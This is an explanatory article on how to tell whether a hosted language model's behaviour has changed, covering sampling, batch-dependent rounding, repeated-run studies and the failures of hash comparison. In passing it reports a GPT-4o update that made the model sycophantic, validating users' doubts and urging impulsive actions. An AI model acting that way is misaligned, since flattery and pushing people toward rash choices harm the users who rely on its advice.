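# Detecting behavioural change in language models: why output hashes fail and how meaning is compared across repeated runs

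## What does it mean for a language model's behaviour to change?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by continuing the text it has received. Companies build services such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini around these models and revise the services often, and people outside the companies want to know when the answers have changed. Asking the same question on two dates and comparing the answers is a poor way to detect a change, because even an unchanged model will usually word its answer differently each time. We therefore first have to decide what counts as a change, which depends on how a model produces an answer.

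### How a model produces an answer

Models write in tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes pieces of words or punctuation marks. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In Barolo's example, after the words "The study found that", a model might give 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men" and smaller probabilities to thousands of others. The software then picks one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. It adds the token to the text, the model computes new probabilities for the next position, and the process repeats until the answer ends. Because each chosen token becomes part of the text that the model continues, one different word near the start can change the rest of the answer.

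A setting called temperature controls how random each choice is. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy customer-service program with a vocabulary of four tokens, each of which stands for an action. The model gives the four tokens raw scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The probability of token *i*, with score *z*ᵢ, is then

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

where *T* is the temperature and the sum runs over all the tokens. With the scores held fixed, the temperature alone has this effect:

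| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate case | Ask to clarify | Deny request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 |

At temperature 1 the program denies the request about once in fifty tries, and at temperature 2 about once in thirteen. The formula would divide by zero at *T* = 0, so the software usually takes the most probable token every time instead. This should make answers repeatable, but on hosted services they often still vary, for reasons to do with computer arithmetic and shared machines.

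A *run* is one submission of a prompt to a model under fixed settings, together with the model's answer. The number of possible answers is enormous. With 50,000 tokens to choose from, Hydari and Iqbal count about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible sequences of just 20 tokens. The probability of any one answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it, so it shrinks quickly as the answer gets longer. Even if the most likely token had a probability of 0.9 at each of 100 steps, the answer made up entirely of those tokens would appear only about three times in 100,000 runs.

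The *output distribution* for a prompt is the set of probabilities of all possible answers under given settings. Sampling token by token draws exactly from this distribution, as *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical treatment of these systems, states formally. Nobody can write down the whole distribution, so an observer can only estimate it by collecting runs. From a single run, the observer learns that an answer is possible but very little about how probable it is.

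### Text, distribution and position

Suppose somebody asks a model in January, and again in June, whether a city of 300,000 people should charge drivers for entering its centre at rush hour. The recorded text, the output distribution and the *position* may each differ between the two dates. The position is what an answer asserts, recommends or refuses, apart from how it is worded. Some of these can change without the others more easily than one might expect.

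Suppose the January answer is "Yes, the city should introduce the charge, because journeys would be shorter", and the June answer is "A charge makes sense here: traffic would move faster." The answers share almost no words but make the same recommendation. An unchanged model routinely produces pairs like this. A hash is a short code computed from the exact bytes of a text. These two answers would have different hashes, but so would two answers that differed only by a comma.

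Now suppose the June answer is identical to the January answer except that "should" has become "should not". Only a few characters differ, but the city has received the opposite advice. Hydari and Iqbal give a similar example from databases. A query for customers whose status is "active" looks almost the same as a query for those whose status is "active" or "pending", but the two return different sets of customers.

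The reversed answer doesn't by itself show that the model has changed. Suppose that in January the model recommends the charge in 70% of runs and opposes it in 30%. Two runs on the same afternoon will then contradict each other with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%. The two recorded answers take different positions, but the distribution they were drawn from may not have changed.

Suppose instead that the shares do move, from 70% for and 30% against in January to 40% for and 60% against in June. Every answer the model gives in June might match some January answer word for word. Yet the model now advises most residents who ask against the charge, whereas in January it advised most of them in favour. Detecting this shift requires counting the answers for and against across many runs from each date, because comparing one saved answer with one new answer can't reveal it.

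The text can also stay identical while the model does not. Imagine that the company retrains the model in March, and that the probability of "Yes" as the opening token falls from 0.95 to 0.55. If "Yes" is still the likeliest opening, and the likeliest token at each later step is the same as before, then at temperature 0 the two answers agree to the last byte. At temperature 1 the June model opens with something other than "Yes" in 45% of runs, up from 5%. So the output distribution has changed at one setting and stayed put at another, which is why a distribution always belongs to a prompt *and* its settings. (The retrained model may also answer other questions quite differently. Agreement on one prompt is agreement on one prompt.)

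A *behavioural change*, then, is a change in the output distribution. To say when it matters for content, write P(*y*) for the probability of answer *y*. The share of a position *a* is the sum of P(*y*) over all the answers that take it:

S(*a*) = Σ P(*y*), over every *y* that takes position *a*

The change is *substantive* when S(*a*) changes for some position *a*. Each share is a sum of answer probabilities, so it can change only if the distribution does. The distribution can change without changing any share if probability shifts between wordings of the same position.

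A provider's summary of an update is a poor guide to whether the model's positions changed. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) make the 28 May update to GPT-5.5 Instant, a ChatGPT model, look like a change of that harmless sort, describing the new version as easier to read, with fewer overly long or bullet-heavy responses. But Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality* quotes Michelle Pokras, a research lead at OpenAI, who said that the new version also improved on factuality and sycophancy. Both concern what answers assert, since sycophancy is the tendency to flatter users and agree with them.

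The formula also depends on a judgement about which answers take the same position. "Yes, provided the buses improve first" might count as support or as a separate position. Two analysts who categorise the same answers differently can disagree about whether a change was substantive without either having made a mistake.

### Who needs the distinction, and why the past is out of reach

Software developers need a definition of behavioural change because many of them build on hosted models, which run on the provider's machines and which customers use over a network. A developer whose program handles refunds can tolerate a reworded apology, but a rise in the share of denied requests is more serious.

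Auditors query a system repeatedly with controlled inputs, without inside access, and report how it behaves. Metaxa and Engler (2026) point out in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* that such studies generally describe a single point in time. If the system's output distribution changes a month later, the published finding no longer describes the current system, and readers may not realise this because the service can keep the same name.

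The need to separate changes in meaning from changes in wording is greatest in research on political information. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, studied models during the campaign season, and *Changing Tunes*, a 2026 conference paper, looks for drift in answers to questions about real regulatory changes. Researchers in this area want to know whether a model has started to refuse a question or to favour one side of it more often, so rewording is noise.

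All of these people face the same obstacle if they begin late. Metaxa and Engler argue that researchers cannot find out afterwards how a model would have answered a question that nobody asked it at the time. Answers that users did receive also tend to disappear. Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results, are gone once the user closes the page, and providers hold the histories that subscribers keep. A scholar who wants to know after an election what a chatbot told voters about their eligibility therefore has no record to consult.

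Metaxa and Engler argue for funding continuous monitoring, but this part of their argument hardly depends on their wider views about AI and politics. The exception is that some companies publish a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its token probabilities, and Barolo notes that researchers can then re-run the exact model. Hosted models offer no such guarantee. OpenAI, for example, announced on 28 May 2026 that it was retiring two older models, o3 and GPT-4.5. A later comparison with a hosted model therefore needs a *baseline*, a sample of answers collected at the reference time. A single saved answer is a bad baseline because it is only one of the many answers the model could have given.

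### What can alter an answer while the name stays the same

A chatbot's name refers to a whole service, of which the language model is one part. Barolo explains that ChatGPT also has a fixed set of instructions, filters against harmful replies and tools for memory. A change in any of these can reach users without a change of name.

The provider can replace the model, most directly by deploying new weights. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, released on 25 April 2025, after which the model validated users' doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026), OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant on 10 February 2026, and developers could access it as "gpt-5.2-chat-latest". Code that used this name would have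 called a different model after the update without being edited. A service can also switch models when a user hits a usage limit. Tech Dev Notes' *ChatGPT Web* (2026), a third-party release log, lists a smaller fallback model that replaces GPT-5.5 Instant in that case and does not appear in the model menu.

The *system prompt* is the standing set of instructions that a provider places ahead of the user's message. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, on 16 April 2026 to keep answers short. Anthropic had found no harm in weeks of testing, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company removed the line on 20 April. Developers who reached the same models through Anthropic's general programming interface saw no effect, so on the same day a model with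 one name behaved differently depending on how it was accessed. The political content of answers changed in May 2025, when Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, made claims about violence against white South Africans. xAI said the cause was an unauthorised change to the system prompt, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

A run's settings also include its defaults, which the provider can change. Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model works before it answers, from high to medium on 4 March 2026 and restored it on 7 April. During that period, users who had kept the default were running the model under different settings than before, even though they had changed nothing themselves.

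Filters that run before or after the model can block a prompt or replace an answer with a refusal. A stricter filter raises the share of refusals that users see, although the model's probabilities don't change.

Behaviour can also change because of the serving software, which passes requests to machines and carries out the sampling. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults from that summer. One gave high probability to tokens that should have been rare, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in answers to English questions. Another sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers with the wrong configuration, 0.8% of them at first and 16% in the worst hour. An outside observer sampling Sonnet 4 in that hour was drawing from a mixture of correctly routed and misrouted requests. The routing was also "sticky", meaning that a user whose request had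 gone to a wrong server was likely to have follow-ups sent there too, so twenty answers from one user's session could misrepresent what other users were getting.

Some causes lie outside the provider's software. A service that searches the web adds the pages it finds to the model's input, and those pages change. A service with stored memory adds facts about the user. If it has noted that the person asking about the rush-hour charge owns a shop in the city centre, the answer may differ from the one a commuter gets, and from the one the shopkeeper got a month earlier. In all these cases the visible question is the same but the full input is different, so a different answer does not show whether the model has changed.

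An outsider who sees only the answers can rarely tell these causes apart, and the provider can struggle too. In both episodes, Anthropic found the first complaints hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in user feedback. One of the 2026 faults kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for an hour. Anthropic's engineers needed more than a week to find it, even with full access to the system.

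## Why does an unchanged model give different text to the same prompt?

Most of the variation that users notice is deliberate and comes from sampling at temperatures above 0, where two runs of one prompt usually diverge within a sentence or two. Sampling uses a pseudorandom number generator, a procedure that turns a starting number, the *seed*, into a long sequence of random-looking numbers. In the customer-service example at temperature 1, the software might look up the order if the next number in the sequence is below 0.637, escalate the case if it is between 0.637 and 0.839, and so on. The same seed always gives the same sequence, so if a developer fixes the seed and the model computes the same probabilities as before, the answer should be the same.

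A fixed seed does not guarantee the same text. Hydari and Iqbal explain that a seed controls the random draws but not the arithmetic that produces the probabilities, and on a hosted service the results of that arithmetic can differ slightly between runs. If the boundary between the first two actions is 0.637000 in one run and 0.636999 in another, a draw between those values selects a different action in each run. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) treats nondeterminism as a shift in token probabilities, which can matter at any temperature. The shift is easiest to study at temperature 0, where there are no random draws.

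### From rounding to a different word

Computers hold most of the numbers inside a language model in floating point, a format that keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Because of this rounding, the order in which numbers are added can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three digits, which is realistic because the 16-bit formats in which providers commonly run models keep two or three. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post that Horace He wrote for Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, gives an example in which eight numbers whose exact sum is zero produce 102 different totals when added in 10,000 random orders.

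A model computes each token's score by adding up thousands of products, layer after layer. The score can vary between runs only if the order of addition changes, and on a hosted service, other people's traffic changes it. The server groups requests that arrive together into a *batch* and processes them in parallel, which uses the hardware far more efficiently than processing them one at a time. A batch might hold three requests at night and sixty at noon.

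The arithmetic runs in *kernels*, small programs for a graphics processor (GPU), which divide up the work according to the size of the batch. A large batch contains enough separate sums to occupy every core of the processor, so each core can add whole sums from start to finish. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the kernel may split each sum into pieces, give the pieces to different cores and add the partial totals at the end. This groups the same numbers differently, which changes the rounding. Thinking Machines Lab demonstrated this by multiplying a single row of numbers by a large table, first alone and then as one of 2,048 rows. The row's result differed between the two calculations, although repeating either one gave exactly the same result each time. *LLM-42* (2026) describes how such differences carry over from one layer of a language model to the next and from one token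 to the next.

At temperature 0, a change in the last digit of a score usually has no visible effect, because the top-scoring token stays the same unless the runner-up is almost level. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran fixed passages through Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, once alone and once in a batch of 32, and compared the model's first choice of next token at 32,640 positions. The first choice changed at 62 of them, or 0.19%. At all 62, the top two scores were within 0.05 of each other, which at temperature 1 corresponds to probabilities about as close as 40% and 38%. Only 4.3% of all positions had scores this close.

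One changed token can alter everything after it, so even a small chance of change per token matters in a long answer. If every token had an independent 0.19% chance of flipping, a 300-token answer would contain at least one flip about 43% of the time. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty had models write out solutions to school mathematics problems, 53.8% of the solutions differed between batch sizes of 1 and 32. Retraining to widen the gap between the top two scores reduced this to 38.1% but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points.

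The same study also found that number format and text length affect how often the problem appears in tests. In a comparison on one GPU, the coarsest 16-bit format gave 320 flips, a finer 16-bit format gave 45, and a 32-bit format, which needs roughly twice the memory and computing, gave none. With batches of 16, the gap between the top two scores shifted at 54.3% of positions in 384-token passages but at none in 512-token passages, apparently because the kernels happened to use the same order of addition at that length. A test using only 512-token passages would therefore have made the model look perfectly repeatable. The training experiments used models with under half a billion parameters, far smaller than those behind commercial chatbots, but Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty cite flip rates of 0.3% to 1.3% for larger models.

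### Batches or threads?

An older explanation also starts from rounding, but attributes the changing order of addition to the GPU's cores. Many cores work at once and each adds its number as soon as it finishes, so the order would vary by chance from run to run. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that he, like many others, had been led to believe this. The two explanations predict different results for someone alone on a private server. That person would still see answers vary if the cores' finishing order were the cause, but should get the same text every time if batch size is.

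Thinking Machines Lab argues that the text varies because batch size varies. The lab multiplied the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical bits every time, which would not happen if the result depended on which core finished first. Some GPU operations do add numbers in the order that cores finish, but generating text typically doesn't require them. A server that received the same set of requests twice would therefore return the same answers twice. An individual user can't arrange this because the other requests in the batch come from other people.

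The post's main experiment sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 distinct completions. The most common appeared 78 times, so two randomly chosen completions would match less than 8% of the time. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City", which doesn't change the facts because Queens is part of New York City. Those 8 completions account for at most 8 of the 80 versions, so the other 992 must have split later into at least 72.

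He then replaced the kernels with *batch-invariant* ones, which add the numbers for each request in the same order regardless of how many other requests are present. All 1,000 completions were identical, but the new kernels were slower. On a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, a server using the open-source program vLLM took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short completions with its normal kernels, 55 seconds with the batch-invariant ones, and 42 seconds after an improvement to one of them. The post describes these kernels as unoptimised.

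The figure of 80 comes from one prompt on one model, so it doesn't show how much variation to expect elsewhere. The causal claim has better support, because other people have since tested it. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty ran every passage alone a second time as a control and found no flips. Suzuki (2026) ran the cleanest test, in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, sending each of 70 prompts five times to an open model, Gemma 4 31B, with eight senders active at once. With batch invariance switched on, all 350 outputs were identical to those the server produced when handling one request at a time. The text varied on 58 of the 70 prompts when batch invariance was switched off and everything else stayed the same. The run took 18% longer with batch invariance on.

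Even at temperature 0, a hosted model can give many different answers to the same prompt, and how often it gives each one depends on how busy the server is. A baseline collected only overnight could therefore differ slightly from one collected at noon, even if the model has not changed.

### Why expert routing may enlarge the effect

Qwen3-235B, like many large models now, is a *mixture of experts*. Each of its layers contains many alternative sub-networks, called experts. A small router scores the experts for every token and sends the token through the few that score highest. If two experts are nearly tied for the last place, a rounding error can change which one is selected, just as it can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. The layer then applies different learned weights to the token, so its output can change much more than the rounding error alone would have changed it,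 and later layers start from this larger difference.

The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Two studies, *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) and *Variational Routing* (2026), test routers with small amounts of noise and compare the experts selected with and without it. Both found the selection brittle, the second mainly in a few groups of layers. But the noise was artificial, and the studies compared sets of experts, not finished answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) also lists routing among the sources of variation that can depend on server load. In the Feynman experiment, batch-invariant kernels removed every difference between the outputs of a mixture-of-experts model, so routing there can only have amplified rounding differences, not added variation of its own.

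### How often does the answer differ, and not only the wording?

The Feynman experiment counted distinct texts, but how often the content differs matters more to anyone watching a model's positions. Atil, Aykent and colleagues measured both in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, first posted in 2024 and published in December 2025 as *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*. They gave five models eight multiple-choice tasks of 100 to 282 questions each, on subjects from European history to college mathematics. Each task came in two forms, with and without worked examples in the prompt. They ran each of the 80 combinations ten times at temperature 0 with a fixed seed.

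They report two agreement rates. The raw rate, TARr@10, is the percentage of questions on which all ten responses match character for character. The answer rate, TARa@10, is the percentage on which all ten responses choose the same option, so that "The answer is a)" and "a) is the answer" count as agreeing. Some results with worked examples in the prompt:

| Task | GPT-4o, same text | GPT-4o, same answer | GPT-3.5 Turbo, same text | GPT-3.5 Turbo, same answer |
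|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical deduction | 36.8% | 99.6% | 34.8% | 84.4% |
| Humorous edits of names | 0.0% | 95.2% | 5.6% | 66.0% |
| European history | 9.1% | 81.2% | 70.9% | 94.5% |
| College mathematics | 0.0% | 50.0% | 76.0% | 89.0% |

On the second task, GPT-4o never produced ten identical responses to a question, yet it chose the same option all ten times on 95.2% of the questions. Comparing the text would have shown a difference on every question, almost always even though the chosen option had stayed the same. But on the mathematics task, GPT-4o changed its chosen option at least once in ten runs on half the questions, although the temperature was 0 and, as far as outsiders could tell, the model was unchanged. So even at temperature 0, a changed answer is weak evidence that the model has changed.

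High agreement between runs doesn't mean high quality. GPT-3.5 Turbo was much more consistent than GPT-4o on college mathematics, but it answered 38% of the questions correctly in its median run, against 69% for GPT-4o.

Atil and colleagues found that accuracy varied by up to 15% between the best and worst of ten runs. They also report a gap of about 70% between "best possible" and "worst possible" performance. The best possible score counts a question as correct if any of the ten runs got it right, and the worst possible score counts it as wrong if any run got it wrong. For Mixtral-8x7B on college mathematics, these scores are 75% and 3%, while the median run scored 31.5%. The gap is the share of questions that the model got right in some runs and wrong in others, not the difference in accuracy between two runs.

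Longer outputs had lower agreement on both rates, which would be expected if each extra token is another chance for the output to change. The effect of expert routing is less clear in the data. Mixtral-8x7B, a mixture of experts, had the lowest answer agreement of the five models on seven of the eight tasks when the prompt included examples. But without examples, it reached 90.4% on the geometric shapes task, compared with 45.6% for GPT-4o.

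Atil and colleagues could only speculate about the cause of the variation, because four of the five models ran only on machines they did not control. They ran Llama-3-8B on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimisations, and its output was deterministic. This is consistent with the batch-size explanation.

### Hosted models in 2026

The models in that study are now old. Suzuki's measurements from October 2026 cover current ones, and they separate wording from content in a similar way. Each request gave a model public US regulatory documents on blood glucose meters and asked whether they met a particular requirement. The model had to return a label (satisfied, not satisfied or cannot determine), a short reason, and quotations as evidence. Suzuki sent 70 such prompts to seven models through two routes each, five times a day on two consecutive days. He requested temperature 0 and seed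 0 wherever the service would accept them. The table gives the number of prompts, out of 70, on which at least one of the first day's five runs differed:

| Model | Route | Label | Cited passages | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini API | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Amazon Bedrock | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude API | 4 | 11 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI API | 6 | 11 | 70 |
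| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude API | 11 | 23 | 70 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Azure OpenAI | 18 | 25 | 70 |

The text changed far more often than the label, as Atil and colleagues also found. The cited evidence changed less often than the text but more often than the label, and runs with the same label often cited different passages. In one case, Claude Opus 5.5 had to check whether a study had used at least two meters, with ten measurements per glucose level on each. Over five runs, it answered once that the requirement was satisfied, once that it was not, and three times that it could not tell. In the "satisfied" and "not satisfied" runs, it cited different studies in the same document.

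Most of this variation can't be attributed to batching. Both OpenAI models and both Claude 5.5 models did not accept a temperature setting and ran at their defaults, so their runs mix deliberate sampling with rounding effects. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the only model that ran at temperature 0 without first generating hidden reasoning. With the same version and settings, its output varied on 31 prompts through Anthropic's own interface and on 2 through Amazon's. When Suzuki turned hidden reasoning down as far as eight of the deployments allowed, label changes became more frequent in seven of them, even though reasoning adds a great deal of text in which a token can flip. For GPT-6 Luna through the OpenAI API, the number of prompts with label changes rose from 14 to 42.

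The probability that two outputs from Gemini 3.8 Flash differed was between 0.01 and 0.09 within a day, but between 0.18 and 0.52 across the two days. One or two labels also changed, though the model name stayed the same. Suzuki doesn't attribute this to a cause, and nobody outside Google could. An observer who had collected runs on only one day would have badly underestimated the normal variation, or mistaken the second day's outputs for those of a new model.

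Suzuki works for the company that sells the deterministic system he compares with these services, so he has an interest in finding them unstable. But other measurements also show that outputs vary. He cites a March 2026 preprint by Rover and colleagues in which repeated outputs at temperature 0 were identical 22% of the time on average for the two models tested on every task. *Transcribe, Then Reason* (2026) reports that two of three repeated Gemini outputs at temperature 0 matched byte for byte and the third differed.

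The rate also depends on the prompt. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), a study of how models write program code, Claude Haiku 4.5 was fully repeatable at temperature 0 in the main experiments but gave six different texts in 50 runs of a longer exercise. The differences were cosmetic, as every version kept the same number of the tests supplied in the prompt. A locally served model in the same study, RNJ-1, produced identical text in 49 of 50 runs. The exception was the first run after startup, which contained all 73 tests, while the other 49 contained only 34.

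In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) tested whether a model's answers to the same prompt vary more across days than within one day. They repeatedly sent byte-identical requests to rank ten candidates and scored the agreement between repeats, which was 0.805 on the same day and 0.800 on different days. The medians for four providers ranged from 0.74 to 0.88. These figures probably overstate how much answers to ordinary questions vary, because the candidates were often nearly equal and one flipped token changes an entire ranking. The comparison between days is more informative, because it shows that nearly all the disagreement between two dates can already be present within a single day.

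### Seeds, fingerprints and deterministic servers

People who run an open model on their own machines can now largely solve the problem. vLLM has a batch-invariant mode, which was still in beta in the version Suzuki tested in October 2026. SGLang, another open-source serving program, has a deterministic mode that builds on the Thinking Machines kernels (LMSYS, *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, 2025). Both modes aim to give a request the same answer whatever else the server is processing. *LLM-42* instead generates text with the ordinary fast kernels and checks the tokens against a deterministic recomputation.

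The guarantee holds only for one type of GPU and one configuration of the serving program. When Suzuki moved his whole system from one GPU model to another with the same software and settings, 34 of 776 labels changed. Two machines with the new GPU model gave identical results, so the change came from the hardware and not from random variation. Suzuki also lowered the limit on how many prompt tokens vLLM processes in one step, from 16,600 to 4,096. This changed more than a hundred of the 776 outputs when eight requests ran at once, but none when requests ran one at a time. vLLM couldn't serve Qwen3.8-27B in the mode that provides the guarantee.

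Zhu and Zhang ran their own server with batch-invariant kernels. Repeats agreed well while the server was quiet, but under concurrent load disagreement rose 8.4-fold, back to about the level of the commercial services. In contrast, Suzuki's eight concurrent senders caused no differences at his original settings. The scheduling limit might explain the conflict, since it causes differences only when several requests compete for it, but nobody has shown that it does.

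Customers of hosted models get much less reproducibility. Suzuki quotes providers' documentation that describes seeds as "best effort" and temperature 0 as not "fully deterministic". *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* tested OpenAI's API with fixed seeds over thousands of completions and found that outputs still diverged, though only at a small number of token positions.

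OpenAI's API can also return a field named system_fingerprint, a code for the configuration that produced an answer. OpenAI intended it for use with the seed, so that developers who got a different answer could check whether the configuration had changed. Zhu and Zhang found that the field does not predict how stable repeated answers are. This is to be expected if batches cause much of the variation, because batch size changes from moment to moment while the configuration stays the same. Answers can therefore differ under the same fingerprint, and a new fingerprint doesn't show that any answer has changed.

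Providers are removing users' control over temperature. OpenAI's GPT-5 series of reasoning models does not let users set it, according to *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), and *Transcribe, Then Reason* notes that Anthropic deprecated it for Claude Opus 4.7. In Suzuki's tests, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 all rejected the setting. Google's models from Gemini 3.6 Flash onward accept a temperature but ignore it, according to Google's documentation, so a researcher can in good faith record "temperature 0" for runs where the setting had no effect.

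## What does a different hash show?

A simple way to monitor a model is to save a hash of its answer to a prompt, hash its answer to the same prompt later, and compare the two hashes. If the hashes differ, the two answers are different. Whether that is evidence that the model has changed depends on how often an unchanged model would give different answers to that prompt.

### How a hash works

The *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), published by the US standards agency NIST, defines SHA-256, which turns a text of almost any length into a 256-bit code. The algorithm pads the text and splits it into 512-bit blocks. It starts from eight fixed 32-bit numbers and mixes the first block into them in 64 rounds of rotating, adding and combining bits. It then mixes the second block into the result, and continues this way through the last block. The hash is the final eight numbers written one after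 another, and it depends on every bit of the text.

A small change to the text spreads through the rounds and changes about half the bits of the code. SHA-224, a shorter variant, gives "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" a code that begins 730e109b. Adding a full stop changes 111 of the 224 bits, and the code then begins 619cba8e. The codes of two unrelated texts would differ by about as many bits. An observer therefore can't tell from two different hashes whether the answers differ by a comma or have nothing in common.

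Cryptographers want this property because hashes protect documents against forgery. NIST calls the algorithms secure because nobody can feasibly find a text that produces a given hash, or two texts that produce the same hash. If similar texts had similar hashes, a forger could alter a contract a little at a time, keep each change that brought the hash closer to the target, and match the target far sooner than by guessing.

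Two different texts could share a hash, since there are more possible texts than hashes, but for two unrelated texts the chance is about 1 in 10⁷⁷. In practice, comparing hashes therefore gives the same result as comparing the answers byte by byte. Its main advantage is that the observer needs to keep only 32 bytes per answer.

### An overstated claim and its correction

AELITIUM is an open-source program that records each request to a hosted model with its response, a hash of each, and a third hash that ties the two together. Its "compare" command takes two records and reports which hashes match. *Tamper-evident evidence bundles for AI outputs*, the developer's description of version 0.2.4, tells users that if the request hash is the same and the response hash is different, the change came from the model and not from their code.

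The part about the code is reasonable, because matching request hashes mean the user's program sent the same request both times. But the part about the model would follow only if an unchanged model always gave the same answer to the same request. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar point out in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* that two identical queries can get different answers purely by chance. AELITIUM's sample code asks GPT-4o for the capital of France without setting a temperature, so the service samples at its default. If the model answered "Paris" last week and "The capital of France is Paris" today, the program would report a change.

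The output distribution can change even when the model's weights stay the same. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a monitoring system that, in controlled tests, detected changes in model version, serving software and quantization (storing weights with fewer digits to save memory).

The description in AELITIUM's code repository, aelitium-v3, is different and probably newer, because it covers features that 0.2.4 lacks. In it, the developer states that AELITIUM does not attribute the cause of a changed response and does not prove that answers with the same meaning have the same hash. Both statements are correct. But AELITIUM's *Trust Boundary*, a separate document on what the records can prove, still describes plain hashes as sufficient for detecting "model drift". Its reason is that a forger would need to control both the record and the place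 where its hash is kept. That is a good reason to trust the record, but it is irrelevant to how often an unchanged model would produce a mismatch.

The project has probably misled few people. A listing of it, posted by catarina_eng (2026) as *Detect when an LLM silently changes behavior for the same prompt*, shows one star on GitHub, one point and four comments. But anyone who saves two answers and compares them is likely to make the same inference.

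### False alarms

How often will the hashes of two answers differ when nothing has changed? Let P(*y*) again be the probability of answer *y*. Two independent runs both give *y* with probability P(*y*) × P(*y*), so the probability that they match on some answer is

M = Σ P(*y*)², over every possible answer *y*

and the false alarm rate is 1 − M. This sum can't exceed the probability of the commonest answer. To see why, replace one of the two factors in each term with the probability of the commonest answer, *p*. No term gets smaller, and the new sum is *p* × Σ P(*y*), which is just *p* because the probabilities add up to 1.

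In the Feynman experiment, this ceiling is 7.8%, the share of the most common completion. If the recorded counts reflect the true probabilities, the match rate is between 1.7% and 7.2%, depending on how the other 922 runs were divided among the other 79 completions. A hash comparison would therefore raise a false alarm at least 92% of the time on an unchanged model, even at temperature 0.

Short answers match far more often than those 1,000-token completions, but checking many of them can still cause false alarms. Suppose a model gives one particular answer to a prompt in 99% of runs, and an observer saves that answer and checks it against a new run once a day. The chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 26%. If the observer checks 100 such prompts daily, the chance of at least one false alarm is 63% each day.

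### Missed changes

A hash comparison can also fail to notice a large change. Suppose that a model answers a question with a single word, "yes" in 95% of runs and "no" in 5%, and that after an update the shares are 70% and 30%. The model now says "no" six times as often. An answer from before the update and an answer from after it match with probability

0.95 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.68

so an observer who compares one old answer with one new one will see identical hashes 68% of the time.

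The hashes differ in 32% of cases with the update and would have differed in 9.5% without it, so a mismatch is some evidence of a change. Suppose the observer thought beforehand that there was a 10% chance of exactly this shift and a 90% chance of no change. By Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, the 10% rises to 27% after a mismatch and falls to 8% after a match. No change is still the more likely explanation in both cases.

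For long answers, a mismatch is almost no evidence that the model has changed. In the Feynman experiment, the hashes would differ in about 93% of comparisons or more without any change. Even if a change made them differ every time, a mismatch would raise the same observer's probability of a change from 10% to at most 10.7%.

The direction of the change matters as well. If the share of "yes" rises from 70% to 95%, an old and a new answer match 68% of the time. Two answers from the old model matched only 58% of the time, so this change makes alarms rarer, and a mismatch is now slight evidence that the model has stayed the same. If the old shares were 50% and 50%, an old and a new answer match half the time whatever the new shares are, so the alarm rate would stay the same even if the model switched to answering "yes" every time.

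### Repairs that still compare wording

One way to make the comparison less strict is to *normalise* both texts, which means rewriting them in a standard form before hashing them. This can remove differences that don't matter, such as an extra space at the end of a line or the order of named fields in JSON, a common format for structured data. *llm-message-hash*, a small programming library, does this for requests to language models. It sorts the fields, drops any that the programmer has told it to ignore, and hashes the rest. For requests to Anthropic's models, it can ignore a caching instruction and a user identifier, since neither changes what the model is asked to do.

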